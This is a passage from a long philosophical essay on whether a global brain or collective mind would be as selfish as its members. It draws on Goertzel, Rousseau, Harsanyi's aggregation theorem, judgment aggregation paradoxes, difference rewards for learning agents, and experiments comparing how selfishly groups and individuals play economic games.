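Russell's argument lacks a premise, but the global brain could still turn out to be as self-centred as he said. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst describe two figures, each made up of four triangles. One figure is a triangle and the other is a rectangle. Inferring that the whole is triangular because its parts are would be bad reasoning about either figure, but the conclusion would be true of the first.

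A new level of organisation does not have to bring new traits, though his critics can make the opposite mistake of assuming that it does. Amplifiers connected together still make an amplifier, even when the strength of its output depends on the wiring. Goertzel expected the global brain's individualism to be inhuman because it would belong to a higher level than ours, but the higher level alone does not guarantee this. If three misers own a company and vote on what it does with its profits, the company will probably hoard money. It resembles its owners because of the way they run it. If they had to hand control to a trustee with instructions to give the profits away, the company would be generous even though its owners were still misers.

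## How the rules for combining members shape what the whole wants

The misers' company became generous once a trustee controlled its money, although the misers had not changed. Goertzel hoped for something similar on a planetary scale. In his reply to Russell, he set human nature aside and called the sanity of a global brain an engineering problem.

### Sanity as an engineering problem

Goertzel noted that people ordinarily call someone insane when his picture of himself and the world is too far from everybody else's. This standard cannot apply to a global brain, which has no society of other global brains to fit into. But Goertzel also thought that every mind contains several subpersonalities, and that in many insane people these do not fit together. In that sense, a global brain's sanity would depend on whether its parts dealt with each other with mutual understanding or talked past one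 another.

He thought good design could bring this about. Connecting intelligent programs at random would not produce an intelligent web, just as connecting pieces of cortex at random would not produce a working brain. A mind needs "not only clever parts, but also clever organization", and he expected the same to be true of a sane mind. Human neuroses would remain, but a smoothly working higher level would keep them in check. Engineers and AI programs could also repair faults in the running system as they appeared. Doctors can repair a human brain only crudely, with drugs or by cutting out tumours.

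Mutual understanding among a system's members is a weak test of whether the system is safe for others, because it can also help the members do harm, as it would help a gang of burglars rob more houses. Goertzel's test would detect members whose selfishness was damaging the whole, as in sense (c), but it could miss a whole that was itself selfish, as in sense (a). Repairs based on the test have the same limitation, because engineers would fix only what the test counts as a fault. If a global brain were wiping out other species while its parts understood one another, they would find nothing to fix.

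Goertzel's main worry was that the most profitable web mind might not be the sanest one, and that commercial forces would then prevent engineers from building the web mind properly. He hoped that a saner web mind would make humanity saner, and that a saner humanity would be less likely to let greed take over the web mind. But a web mind built for profit could equally make people greedier, and those people would then build its successor.

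Philosophers and economists have worked out what happens when particular rules combine the wishes of a group's members, sometimes with surprising results, so we don't have to build a global brain to find out whether organisation matters as much as Goertzel thought.

### Selfish votes that cancel out

In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762, Standard Ebooks edition), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the "will of all" from the "general will". The will of all is the sum of what people want for themselves, while the general will concerns only the common interest. Rousseau thought the general will is what remains of that sum after taking away "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another".

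He doesn't explain this arithmetic, but it might work as follows. Three selfish farmers owe a levy for the upkeep of the river banks, and each proposes a law that would exempt only himself. Each proposal fails by two votes to one, so all three farmers pay and the banks hold. But if the first two agree to vote for each other's exemptions, both exemptions pass by two votes to one, and the third farmer has to pay for the banks alone, even though none of the farmers has become more selfish.

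Rousseau worried about this kind of agreement. A faction's will, he wrote, is general in relation to its members but particular in relation to the state, and if one faction outgrows all the others, a merely private opinion prevails. He preferred a state with no factions or, failing that, as many as possible, all of equal strength. He even thought that well-informed citizens would always decide well if they did not communicate with one another.

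This is nearly the opposite of what the Global Brain Group wanted. Mayer-Kress relied on strong communication to restrain selfish parts, and Goertzel wanted the parts to understand each other. Both sides have a point. The farmers must talk to organise repairs, but the first two must also talk to cheat the third. A worldwide network makes both kinds of conversation easier. But Rousseau was too confident about isolated voters. If all three farmers wrongly believe the banks are sound, their errors will not cancel out, and nobody will vote for a levy.

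A selfish wish that everyone shares also survives the vote. If every citizen wants the neighbouring country's water, no opposing wish cancels it out. By Rousseau's own reasoning about factions, a country's general will is only a particular will in relation to the rest of the world.

### Adding up the members' welfare

The economist John Harsanyi replaced Rousseau's loose arithmetic with a theorem about utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Utilities are numbers that represent how strongly somebody prefers one outcome to another, and we can measure them with gambles. If Anna has no preference between five barrels of water for certain and a coin toss for twelve barrels or none, then her utility for five barrels is halfway between her utilities for none and for twelve.

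Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem's conditions roughly as follows:

1. Each member's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, which ranks a gamble by the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The ranking on behalf of the whole group follows the same theory.
3. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good for the group. If some member also finds it better, it is better for the group.

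Anyone who accepts these conditions must rank outcomes for the group by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Mongin (1994) gives the formula, which for *n* members is:

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*

Here *u* is the group's utility, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' utilities, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are their weights, and *b* is a constant that does not affect the ranking.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) compares two coin tosses to explain why conditions about gambles lead to addition. Suppose Anna wants a barrel of water and Boris wants a sack of grain. In the first toss, heads gives both of them what they want and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives Anna her water and tails gives Boris his grain. Each has an even chance in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and by the third condition the group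 must be indifferent too. If the group's utility is zero when both get nothing, half its utility from satisfying both must equal half its utility from satisfying only Anna plus half its utility from satisfying only Boris. Doubling both sides shows that the group's utility from satisfying both is the sum of its utilities from satisfying each alone.

The third condition also rules out any good of the group's own. If every member is indifferent between two outcomes, the group must be indifferent too, even if one outcome would make the state far more powerful. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, Harsanyi meant to exclude "the separate interests of a superindividual state". His theorem therefore assumes that the whole has no group-level self-interest, so it is not evidence that a global mind would have none. The theorem also describes how to judge on a group's behalf, and real governments may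 not judge that way.

It can show what happens to the members' selfishness when somebody applies such a rule. Suppose three members care only about themselves. Policy P would give them 10, 0 and 0 units of utility, and policy Q would give them 4 each. Q would also reduce an outsider's utility by 20 units.

| | First member | Second member | Third member | Members' sum | Outsider | Sum including outsider |
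|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Q** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | −20 | −8 |

With equal weights, Q has the higher total, 12 to 10, although the first member opposes it. His selfish preference still counts, because the total includes the 6 units he would lose, but the other two would gain 8 between them. The ranking is therefore impartial among the three members even though none of them is impartial.

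The members' sum leaves out the outsider's utility, so the group would impose a loss of 20 on him for a total gain of 2. Summing removes the members' partiality towards themselves in their dealings with one another, but not their indifference to outsiders. Including the outsider's utility would reverse the result without changing anyone's motives.

Equal weights are an extra assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive them from impartiality, the principle that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. This principle makes sense only if we can compare different people's well-being. Without impartiality, the first member might have more influence than the others. If his utility counted for more than 4/3 times theirs, the sum would favour P, and the whole would serve his selfish interests and leave the others worse off. A rich or well-connected member might easily have that much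 influence over a real government.

A rule that adds utilities still passes on the members' attitude to outsiders. Suppose each member remained selfish towards the other two but minded the outsider's loss a tenth as much as an equal loss of his own. Q would then be worth only 2 to each member, or 6 in all, and the sum would favour P. Any concern above one-thirtieth would be enough, because the sum counts the concern of all three. Weak sympathy for an outsider can therefore change the collective's choice if many members share it.

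A trait of the members can also become a different trait in the whole. Suppose the figures 10, 0 and 4 measure well-being, and the members are so cautious about risk that each one's utility is the square root of their well-being. P then scores about 3.2 and Q scores 6, a much wider gap in favour of the equal policy than before. If the members love risk and their utility is the square of their well-being, P scores 100 and Q only 48. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the theorem links the attitude to risk with the attitude to inequality. A population of cautious egoists would produce a whole that gives priority to the worst off, although none of the members cares about the worst off.

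The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities measured through gambles need not measure well-being, so adding them up might not promote anyone's welfare in the ordinary sense. Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" probably did not refer to any one precise quantity, so the dispute is mostly about words. Whichever of them is right, the sum still leaves out the outsider.

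### Judgments that no member holds

Courts, boards and parliaments vote yes or no, often on several connected questions. Like most real groups, they have no utility figures to add up. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) studied what can happen when groups vote on connected questions.

Suppose the country in the river valley has a water board with three members. They agree that the country should share its water if the neighbour needs it and the country can spare it, and that otherwise it should not. They vote as follows:

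| | They need water | We can spare it | So share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First member** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Second member** | yes | no | no |
| **Third member** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

A majority of the board accepts each reason for sharing, but a majority also refuses to share, so the board is inconsistent even though every member is consistent. This can happen because a different majority accepts each reason, and only the first member accepts both.

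List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They looked for a procedure that always gives a group a complete and consistent set of judgments, including everything that follows logically from them. No procedure can guarantee this while meeting three further conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of rational views among the members.
2. It treats the members alike, so it does not matter who holds which view.
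3. It treats the questions alike, so two questions that receive the same votes get the same answer.

Groups must therefore give something up, and in this case their choice determines whether the neighbour gets any water. The board will share if it votes only on the reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. It could instead let one member decide, in which case the outcome would depend on which member it chose. Or it could accept only propositions that more than two-thirds of the members support, a threshold high enough to prevent contradictions among three propositions. But then nothing would pass, so the board would remain undecided and the neighbour's fields would dry up.

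A group that votes on reasons can even do something that all its members oppose. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do it if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them rejects a different one of these claims, so nobody supports the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, and if the group reasons from those majorities, it will make the sacrifice.

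The same thing could also happen with worse results. Suppose the water board agrees to take some of the neighbour's water only if the country needs it more, the law allows it and the neighbour will suffer no lasting harm. If each member doubts a different one of these conditions, all three will still pass, and the board will take water that none of its members thinks it should take. So a whole can behave better or worse than any of its members would have in its place.

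Groups face a similar problem over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes by majority to promise tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes may require cuts that most members now oppose. If the party keeps its word, it will follow a policy of its own rather than just the majority's current wishes. This supports the view that a group can have something like a mind of its own. List also defends this view in his work on group agents.

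But the result concerns judgments, and a group can have its own judgments without having its own interests. It also doesn't show that a procedure can make selfish people generous, because the members of the water board had already agreed to share water under certain conditions. Thorough egoists would have refused to agree to that.

A group can also closely resemble one of its members. Suppose the number of members is odd and we can line them up so that, on every question, those who vote yes stand on one side and those who vote no on the other. List showed that majority voting is then consistent and the group holds exactly the views of the person in the middle. If a global mind worked this way, we could learn a good deal about it by studying its median member. Nobody knows whether we could line up eight billion people this way, but it seems very unlikely.

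### A market is not one big shopper

A global mind might not combine its members' wishes by voting. Heylighen compared it to a market, which responds to what people buy without their having to agree on anything. Economists often describe a market's consumers as if they were one "representative" individual who always buys what he likes best. Kirman (1992) argued in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this is unjustified and usually misleading, even if every real consumer is perfectly rational.

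In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that the rationality of individual consumers places few limits on their combined demand. They considered consumers who each own some goods, trade them at market prices and choose what they like best among the things they can afford. The consumers' combined demand changes smoothly as prices change, stays the same if all prices double, and has the same total value as the goods they own. Leaving aside prices close to zero, any pattern of demand with these three properties could come from some group of rational people, provided there are at least as many consumers as goods.

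A small example shows how consistency can disappear. Anna owns 20 loaves and always wants two loaves with each bottle of wine. Boris owns 20 bottles and always wants two bottles with each loaf. They sell what they own and buy what they want.

| | Anna wants | Boris wants | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loaf £2, bottle £1** | 16 loaves, 8 bottles | 5 loaves, 10 bottles | 21 loaves, 18 bottles |
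| **Loaf £1, bottle £2** | 10 loaves, 5 bottles | 8 loaves, 16 bottles | 18 loaves, 21 bottles |

In both cases Anna and Boris have £60 to spend between them. When bread is expensive, they choose the basket with more bread, although the other would cost only £57. When wine is expensive, they choose the basket with more wine, although the first basket would now cost £57. A single shopper who made both choices would be inconsistent, because he would prefer each basket to the other. Anna and Boris can make both choices without inconsistency because expensive bread makes Anna rich, so her taste for bread counts for more in the total, and expensive wine does the same for Boris and his taste for wine.

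In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv asked when a single agent could "inherit" the structure of a population's preferences. They found that this is possible only under strong restrictions. One is that each person's utility must rise linearly with what he receives, so that a tenth loaf of bread adds as much utility as the first. Few people value anything that way. According to the encyclopedia entry *Representative Agent*, economists who rely on representative agents commit the fallacy of composition, which is also the flaw in Russell's argument.

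However, these results concern consistency, not motives. Anna could be buying for an orphanage and Boris for a hospital, and their combined demand would be the same. So the results do not show that selfish people make an unselfish market, or the reverse. They also show only what could happen. If most consumers have similar tastes and incomes, their combined demand may be quite orderly in practice.

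They still matter for the inheritance claim, because self-interest requires a reasonably steady aim. A system that preferred each of two baskets to the other would have no good of its own to pursue at anybody's expense. Kirman notes that economists commonly credit Adam Smith's "invisible hand" with making selfish behavior socially satisfactory. If he is right about representative individuals, testing that claim requires asking how Anna, Boris and people with nothing to sell fared, rather than whether the market got what it wanted.

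### Paying selfish agents to serve a common goal

Goertzel wanted engineers to arrange the parts of a global brain so that the parts worked together, but he did not give a method for dealing with selfish parts. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked at NASA, developed one in the late 1990s for large collections of computer programs. Each program learned by trial and error to increase only its own reward. Wolpert and Tumer asked what reward each program should get so that together they would achieve the designer's overall goal.

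Their best-known answer pays each agent the difference it makes:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* without *i*)

*G* measures how well the whole collection is doing, and *z* describes what all the agents are doing. The second term is how well the collection would have done if agent *i* had been absent or had taken some fixed default action. Wolpert and Tumer called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like without him.

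The agent cannot affect the second term, which describes a world without it. It can therefore increase its own reward only by increasing *G*, so a purely selfish agent will work for the common goal. Rewarding every agent with the whole of *G* would also align their interests, but in a large group they would learn very little from it. One agent among a million could hardly tell whether its reward rose because of its own actions or the others'. Subtracting the second term removes most of that noise.

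Suppose ten farmers can each install a pump on the same aquifer. Each pump yields less as more are installed, so with *n* pumps each earns 10 − *n*. If each farmer keeps what his own pump earns, even the ninth gains 1 by installing one, though the nine pumps together then earn only 9. The highest possible total is 25, with five pumps.

Suppose each farmer is now paid the difference his pump makes to the total, which is *G* = *n*(10 − *n*) for *n* pumps. The fifth pump raises the total from 24 to 25, so its owner gets 1. A sixth would lower it from 25 to 24, so its owner would lose 1 and doesn't run it. As with the cod, the rule explains the improvement, since the farmers are as selfish as before and the aquifer yields nearly three times as much.

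In 1999, Wolpert and Tumer, with Kevin Wheeler, tested the method on a well-known puzzle about a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. Each simulated customer had to learn when to go. With suitably designed rewards, the customers spread out almost as well as possible and avoided the overcrowding that private rewards tend to produce. The test shows that the mathematics can work with imperfect learners, but these customers were simple programs whose only motive was a number chosen by the designers. Real people have other motives, and they can lie about how much water they pump. Whoever pays them also has to estimate what would have happened without each person, which is much harder in a society than in a simulation.

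The method works equally well for bad goals. Suppose every pump takes 6 units of water from the neighbouring country. With five pumps, the farmers earn 25 and the neighbour loses 30, and the reward scheme will reliably produce this result because *G* leaves out the neighbour's loss. If the designer subtracts that loss, *G* becomes *n*(10 − *n*) − 6*n*, which is highest with two pumps. The same selfish farmers will then stop at two, so whether the whole exploits its neighbour depends on what the designer puts into *G*.

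### Who writes the rules

This makes Goertzel's worry about profit more precise. A company that builds a network can use its own profits as *G*, and well-designed rewards will then make everyone in the network serve those profits very efficiently. The parts may understand one another perfectly, so the network could pass Goertzel's test of sanity. The whole would then serve its owners' selfishness, much as Niebuhr's nation may serve its statesmen's.

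Selfish people will also compete to write the rules. In the two-policy example, the first member would like his utility to count double, because the sum would then favour P. If he can set the weights, an impartial rule will never come into force. Members' motives can therefore determine which rules the whole adopts, even if those rules then determine how the motives affect what it does.

Harsanyi also proposed a thought experiment in which someone chooses between policies with an equal chance of taking anyone's place. A selfish chooser who might turn out to be any of the three members can expect 10/3 from P and 4 from Q, so he will choose Q. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who did not know their place in society would look only at the worst position. They would also choose Q, since the worst-off member gets 4 under Q and nothing under P.

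People are sometimes in roughly this position, for example when they write rules that will apply for generations and cannot tell whom the rules will favour. But they usually know that they will be members. A chooser who might also turn out to be the outsider can expect 2.5 from P and −2 from Q, so he switches to P. Rawls's chooser switches as well, because the worst position under Q is now −20. Uncertainty about their future place in their own country gives selfish citizens a reason to treat one another fairly, but no reason to spare the farmers downstream.

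## Whether real groups act more selfishly than their members

Citizens can write fair rules for themselves and still take water from neighbouring communities. Niebuhr thought people generally treat outsiders worse as a group than they would on their own. Psychologists and economists have tested this in the laboratory, usually by paying students small sums to play the same simple game alone or in groups.

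### A game in which competing pays

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or compete. In the standard version used by Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, two players such as Anna and Boris would earn these credits towards a reward:

| | Boris cooperates | Boris competes |
|---|---|---|
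| **Anna cooperates** | 60 each | Anna 20, Boris 80 |
| **Anna competes** | Anna 80, Boris 20 | 40 each |

Anna and Boris each earn 20 more by competing, whatever the other does. But if both compete, they get 40 each instead of the 60 each they would get if both cooperated.

Groups can play the same game against each other. The psychologist John Thibaut called the usual result a "discontinuity effect", because people who are friendly as individuals often become hostile when their groups meet. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons from 48 experiments and found that groups generally compete more than individuals do. The gap was larger when the players' interests conflicted severely, when they could talk freely, and when group members had to reach a joint decision. It was smaller when the experimenter had the opponent respond to each player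 in kind. Competing against such an opponent soon backfires, so groups seem to hold back when it benefits them.

For their 2025 experiment, Wildschut and Insko recruited 398 students at the University of Southampton, most of them women. Each student played once. Some thought they were playing against another student, and the rest thought they belonged to a group of about ten whose majority vote would decide how to treat another group. Each group member stood to earn as much as a lone player.

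Seventy-four per cent of the students in groups competed, compared with 63 per cent of those playing alone. A gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred if being in a group made no difference, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence on its own. But it is one of the largest on the subject, and its result agrees with those of most earlier experiments. The gap was wider in the standard game, where 69 per cent of students in groups competed, compared with 43 per cent of those playing alone. It was narrower when one side had more power over the payoffs, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Having more power than the other side made students more competitive, whether they played alone or in a group.

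Each student in this experiment sat alone and circled a choice. The "groups" never met, and nobody counted their votes. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they believe they are acting for a group, and their behaviour changed even though no group had formed. This is a problem for the inheritance claim, which assumes that members are already selfish and pass their selfishness on to the group.

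### Distrust, greed and loyalty

One proposed cause of the discontinuity effect is distrust. People expect groups to compete, so they compete to protect themselves. If Anna expects Boris to compete, she gets 40 by competing and only 20 by cooperating. The students who thought they were playing against a group did expect slightly worse of their opponents. Someone who competes only out of fear would cooperate with an opponent he trusted, so his choice is poor evidence of selfishness.

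The other explanations involve greed. Members of a group can encourage one another to take the money, and each can avoid blame by staying anonymous within the group. They may also feel they owe it to their group to compete, or tell themselves they are doing it for the other members.

*Source of the discontinuity effect* (Winquist and Larson, 2004) separated the effect of playing against a group from the effect of being in one. It found evidence for both, but more for the effect of being in a group, so distrust of opposing groups is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The distinction matters for a global mind, which would have no other global mind to distrust.

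Wildschut and Insko also asked the students why they had chosen as they did. Those in groups said they cared more about earning as much as possible and about earning more than the other side. The wish to win matched the pattern of competition most closely. But the students answered after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying their choice. Wanting to win is also different from self-interest. If Anna is purely selfish, she wants the 80 credits and doesn't care what Boris gets. If she wants to win, she is also pleased that he gets only 20. She would compete in either case, so her choice in the game doesn't show which motive she has.

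*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) reports an experiment that conflicts with the idea that people compete because they can hide in a group. In it, 236 female students played a game once, either as individuals or in three-person groups that would share their earnings equally. Before choosing, each student talked to her opponent by video for a minute. Some expected to meet the people on their own side afterwards and discuss their choices, while others expected to leave separately, with their choices kept secret.

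| | Playing as individuals | Playing as group members |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected to discuss their choices** | 14% competed | 50% competed |
| **Expected secrecy** | 17% competed | 26% competed |

The gap in the second row was not statistically significant, so the discontinuity effect did not clearly appear when group members could choose in secret. They competed most when their own side would learn what they chose. Students in groups were also more likely to think that their own side wanted them to compete, and this belief predicted their choices only when they expected to discuss those choices. Loyalty, or fear of disappointing one's own side, explains this experiment better than anonymity does, though anonymity may still matter in other settings, such as when people never see those they harm.

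A water minister in the river valley who has to report to parliament might therefore drive a harder bargain with the neighbouring country than one who negotiates in secret. Wildschut and colleagues cite bargaining studies in which representatives who had to answer to their own side made fewer concessions and reached fewer agreements. But they also cite evidence that among negotiators with a strongly collectivist outlook, having to answer to their own side increased cooperation with the other. The Southampton students were all women at a British university, so their behaviour may not be typical of people elsewhere.

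Conscientious people may make a group more competitive. Wildschut and Insko cite research in which guilt-prone people competed less than others when playing as individuals, but more when playing for a group whose welfare they had in mind. This fits Niebuhr's view that patriotism turns individual unselfishness into national egoism.

### How a generous majority gives way

When members do talk, a competitive minority can have disproportionate influence. Wildschut and colleagues' paper on accountability describes an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three chose individually whether to compete or cooperate, then discussed what their group should do. When two of the three had wanted to compete, the group competed in 91 per cent of cases, but when two had wanted to cooperate, it cooperated in only 48 per cent.

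Suppose four people in ten would compete if they played alone, and they form groups of three at random. If every group followed its majority, about 35 per cent of groups would compete, compared with 40 per cent of individuals. If groups instead followed the pattern in the experiment, about 55 per cent would compete. So a group can be more competitive than its members were before they talked. Wildschut and colleagues think this happens because arguments for competing fit what members already believe they owe their own side. If so, one person who makes such an argument may persuade the other two.

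### Two experiments with dictators

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player may refuse to cooperate out of greed or out of fear of what the other player will do. The dictator game removes the fear. One person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger, who has no say. The amount given is therefore a fairly direct measure of generosity.

Two experiments in which teams played the dictator game seem to disagree. *A Laboratory Study of Group Polarisation in the Team Dictator Game* (Cason and Mui, 1997) found that the more generous member of a pair tended to dominate the pair's decision. *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered* (Luhan, Kocher and Sutter, 2007, revised 2009) found that teams gave less than individuals and that the most selfish member had the most influence.

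| | Cason and Mui | Luhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Team size** | two | three |
| **Discussion** | face to face | anonymous electronic chat |
| **Share given by individuals** | 26% | 19% |
| **Share given by teams** | 28% | 11% |
| **Most influential member** | the more generous | the most selfish |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In *Suggested further reading*, an annotated list of studies, Charness and Sutter report that teams in Cason and Mui's experiment did not differ significantly from individuals in how much they gave. The experiment is therefore better evidence that teams can be about as generous as individuals than that they are more generous.

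Luhan and colleagues ran their experiment with 220 students at the University of Innsbruck. In the main part, 90 students acted as dictators, deciding how much of five euros to give away. They did this three times, first alone, then in a team and then alone again. The experimenters used the first-round choices to form teams of three, each with a relatively selfish member, a moderate one and a generous one. On average, the students gave 94 cents alone and 54 cents in teams. Another 20 dictators, who decided alone in all three rounds, gave about the same each time, so repetition probably did not cause the lower giving in teams.

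The finding about the most selfish member is less secure. About a third of the dictators gave nothing in the first round, so the most selfish member of a typical team had probably given nothing. The estimate of that member's influence must depend heavily on the few teams whose most selfish member had given something. All three members' first gifts together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in what the teams gave. The teams also gave more than nothing on average, so they were not simply copying their most selfish member.

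The recorded chats suggest how the teams came to give less. In 22 of the 30 teams, somebody argued for keeping more "for ourselves", though nobody said outright that the team should be selfish. Members of 17 teams mentioned fairness, but in 11 of those teams they used it to justify giving less, for example by saying that the recipients would not have shared either. Somebody deciding alone can make the same excuse but has no teammates who might agree with it.

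The students also gave less after working in a team. When they decided alone again, they gave 66 cents on average, down from 94 cents at the start. Nearly all those whose team had given less than their own first gift now gave less themselves, but those whose team had given more did not consistently increase their gifts. In this experiment, members picked up selfishness from their teams, the reverse of what Russell feared.

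Luhan and colleagues doubt that team size explains the difference between the two experiments, since an earlier prisoner's dilemma study found no difference between groups of two and three. They think the way the teams met is a more likely reason. Cason and Mui called each pair to the front of the room, so everyone could see who was deciding together, and then let the pair talk in a hallway. The Innsbruck students never learned who their teammates were. Other experiments have found that dictators give more when people can identify them, even if nobody learns what they gave.

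Results from a wage game support this explanation. One player offers a wage and the other chooses how much costly effort to make in return. Charness and Sutter report that teams using electronic chat offered lower wages and made less effort than individuals. Teams that met face to face offered about the same wages as individuals and made more effort. This is only indirect evidence about the dictator game, and a better test would compare both kinds of discussion in that game.

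Local habits may also have mattered. Cason and Mui thought that people in a team move towards what they believe others approve of. The Innsbruck students gave less to begin with, and their chats suggest that they considered small gifts normal, so the same process could have made their teams less generous.

If the medium does make the difference, that matters for a global mind whose members would mostly know one another through a network. But people on the web often know who they are talking to, and many can see each other, so their situation differs somewhat from that of the anonymous students in Innsbruck.

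### Better reasoning or greater selfishness

Economists often summarise these experiments by saying that groups are more rational than individuals. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) concludes that groups are more likely to choose as standard game theory predicts. A second review, *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (2012), covers 25 years of research and finds that groups come closer to the theory's assumption of "rationality and selfishness". Rationality and selfishness are different, so a group can come closer to the prediction because it reasons better, because it cares less about others, or both.

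Some tasks test only reasoning. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) describes a well-known question about whether Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who used to campaign for social justice, is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In early research, 85 per cent of individuals got this wrong. Pairs and groups of three made fewer mistakes. The result has nothing to do with selfishness, because nobody gains at another person's expense by answering correctly.

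In another task, players choose a number between 0 and 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to half the average of the others' choices. If the others choose at random, the best choice is about 25. If they all work this out and choose 25, the best choice is about 12, and so on towards zero. Groups choose lower numbers than individuals, which suggests that they think further ahead. Individuals also want to win, so groups need not be greedier to choose lower numbers.

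The trust game tests both reasoning and selfishness. The first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second decides how much to return. Conversable Economist reports that groups send less and return less than individuals. A first player who sends less may be selfish, but may also have reasoned that he won't get much back. The second player doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do, so returning less is much better evidence of selfishness.

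The individual studies disagree on this point. Charness and Sutter describe one study in which groups sent about as much as individuals but returned significantly less, and another in which groups sent significantly less but returned only slightly less. The first supports the view that groups are more selfish, while the second could simply mean that they are more cautious.

The ultimatum game is like the dictator game, except that the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more of the money for themselves than individuals did. The groups may have been greedier, or better at judging how little the other side would accept.

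Groups don't always reason better than individuals, either. Charness and Sutter list studies of risky choices that found groups more cautious than individuals, less cautious, or about the same. Two studies of auctions found that groups paid too much about as often as individuals did. In the prisoner's dilemma, two groups that both make the "better" self-interested decision end up poorer than two that cooperate.

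Better reasoning would not in itself make a global mind selfish, since it helps with generous aims as much as with greedy ones. The experiments give fairly good reason to expect a group to pursue its aims more effectively, at least on problems with a right answer, but they are weaker evidence of what those aims will be.

### Who received the winnings

In the experiments by Wildschut and by Luhan and their colleagues, whatever a group won was meant to go to its members. When a team in Innsbruck kept four euros, each member took home four euros. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a group was pursuing its own good, which is sense (a) of inheriting, or serving its members' selfish wishes, which is sense (b). Each Innsbruck team may just have been three people helping one another get more money.

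An experimenter could separate the group's self-interest from its members' by paying the winnings into a group fund that no member can ever spend. If the members still competed harder than they did for themselves, that would be evidence of group-level self-interest. Even then, the group's selfishness might come from its members' loyalty, as in the experiment on accountability.

The groups were also small, with two to about ten members, most of them students who spent less than an hour on the task. Diary studies have found the discontinuity effect in everyday life too, so it is probably not just a product of the laboratory. But we cannot safely extrapolate from groups this small to eight billion people. Each group also had outsiders to compete with or give money to. The experiments do count against the argument that decent people would naturally form a decent global brain, because people who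 treat individuals decently may not do so when they act for a group.

### Insects that choose badly alone

Biologists have compared how well insect colonies and single insects make choices. These comparisons did not measure selfishness, but they bear on the wider question of whether a group must have its members' faults.

Single insects sometimes have circular preferences, like a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes foraging wasps that chose inconsistently because they first went mainly by the amount of food and later by its location. Honey bee workers also chose inconsistently among artificial flowers that differed in height and sweetness. But according to *Decision Rules and Group Rationality*, animal groups can choose rationally even if their members are irrational and do not examine every option.

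*Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) explains one way a group can choose the better of two options without any member comparing them. Suppose each of 100 ants can only accept or reject an option, and accepts it if its quality reaches her own threshold. If the thresholds run evenly from 1 to 100, an option of quality 60 gets 60 acceptances and one of quality 40 gets 40, so the colony can pick the better option by majority. If every ant had a threshold of 30, both options would get 100 acceptances, and the colony could not tell which was better.

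Yamamoto and Hasegawa found that colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* preferred the better of two options and that their workers had different thresholds. The colony's skill depends on this variety, so nobody could predict it from the average ant alone. The same may be true of selfishness in human groups, where it is hard to predict from the average citizen's generosity how far one determined member can sway the rest.

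Colonies can also have faults that their members lack. In many species, individuals that choose an option attract others, which then attract still more. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show that the best strength for this attraction depends on the number of options. A colony that chooses well between two food sources may therefore choose worse among five, and adding an option can change which one it prefers. This may explain some of the irrational choices by ants and slime moulds that Levin cites as signs of a collective mind.

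Choosing food well doesn't make a colony greedier than its ants, so these studies don't directly support either side on selfishness. They are also an uncertain guide to how well humanity would choose. As *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* points out, animal groups often learn quickly and clearly whether a choice was good, while human groups may get ambiguous results after a long delay. For example, ants that choose poor food may soon go hungry, but a government that burns too much coal may leave office decades before the worst damage occurs.

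## How evolution turned selfish parts into organisms

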